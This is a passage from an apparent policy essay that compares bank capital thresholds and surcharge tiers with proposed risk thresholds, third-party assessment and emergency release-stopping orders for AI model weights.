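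Simple thresholds also attract lobbying and lawsuits. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that banks want the dollar thresholds for stricter capital rules to rise with the economy, and MetLife's lawsuit concerned a yes/no decision. A formula gives lobbyists more terms to argue about, but changing one term gains them less than avoiding the label entirely.

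Discretion over test results is a more serious worry for AI, because developers produce most of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues reply that setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its result is acceptable. They concede that companies will then be tempted to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, require outside assessors, or ask each assessor to estimate only one step, such as how much a model helps someone acquire a virus.

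Finer tiers also create more lines. When the Fed proposed steps of 0.1 percentage points in an earlier package, senior bankers complained of "death by one thousand cuts", according to *Banks fear G-Sib tweak will increase capital volatility*. They are right that the surcharge would change more often. If a bank's score rises by 15 points in a year, it has a 15% chance of crossing a line when lines are 100 points apart, as they are now, and a 75% chance when they are 20 points apart. But the average increase in the surcharge is 0.075 percentage points in both cases. Smaller steps make changes more frequent but smaller, and a bank gains less by staying just below a line. The Fed seems unmoved by the complaint. On 1 December 2026 it said it expected to finalise the surcharge rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

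A duty to try milder measures first can delay urgent action. In 2019, the American council that designated MetLife adopted guidance to try to deal with risky activities across the industry before designating any single company. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen estimated in 2023 that a designation could take six years under that guidance, and the council dropped it later that year.

The delay comes mostly from having to try each milder measure in turn. Under the supply chain law, an official who finds that no milder measure is reasonably available may go straight to exclusion without trying milder ones first. An order like ARI's 72-hour one could speed this up further by letting the official act first and justify the order afterwards. If an official learned on a Friday that a developer was about to publish dangerous weights, she could stop the release that day and have until Monday to ask a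 court for more time. If the judge asked about filters, she could explain that anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.
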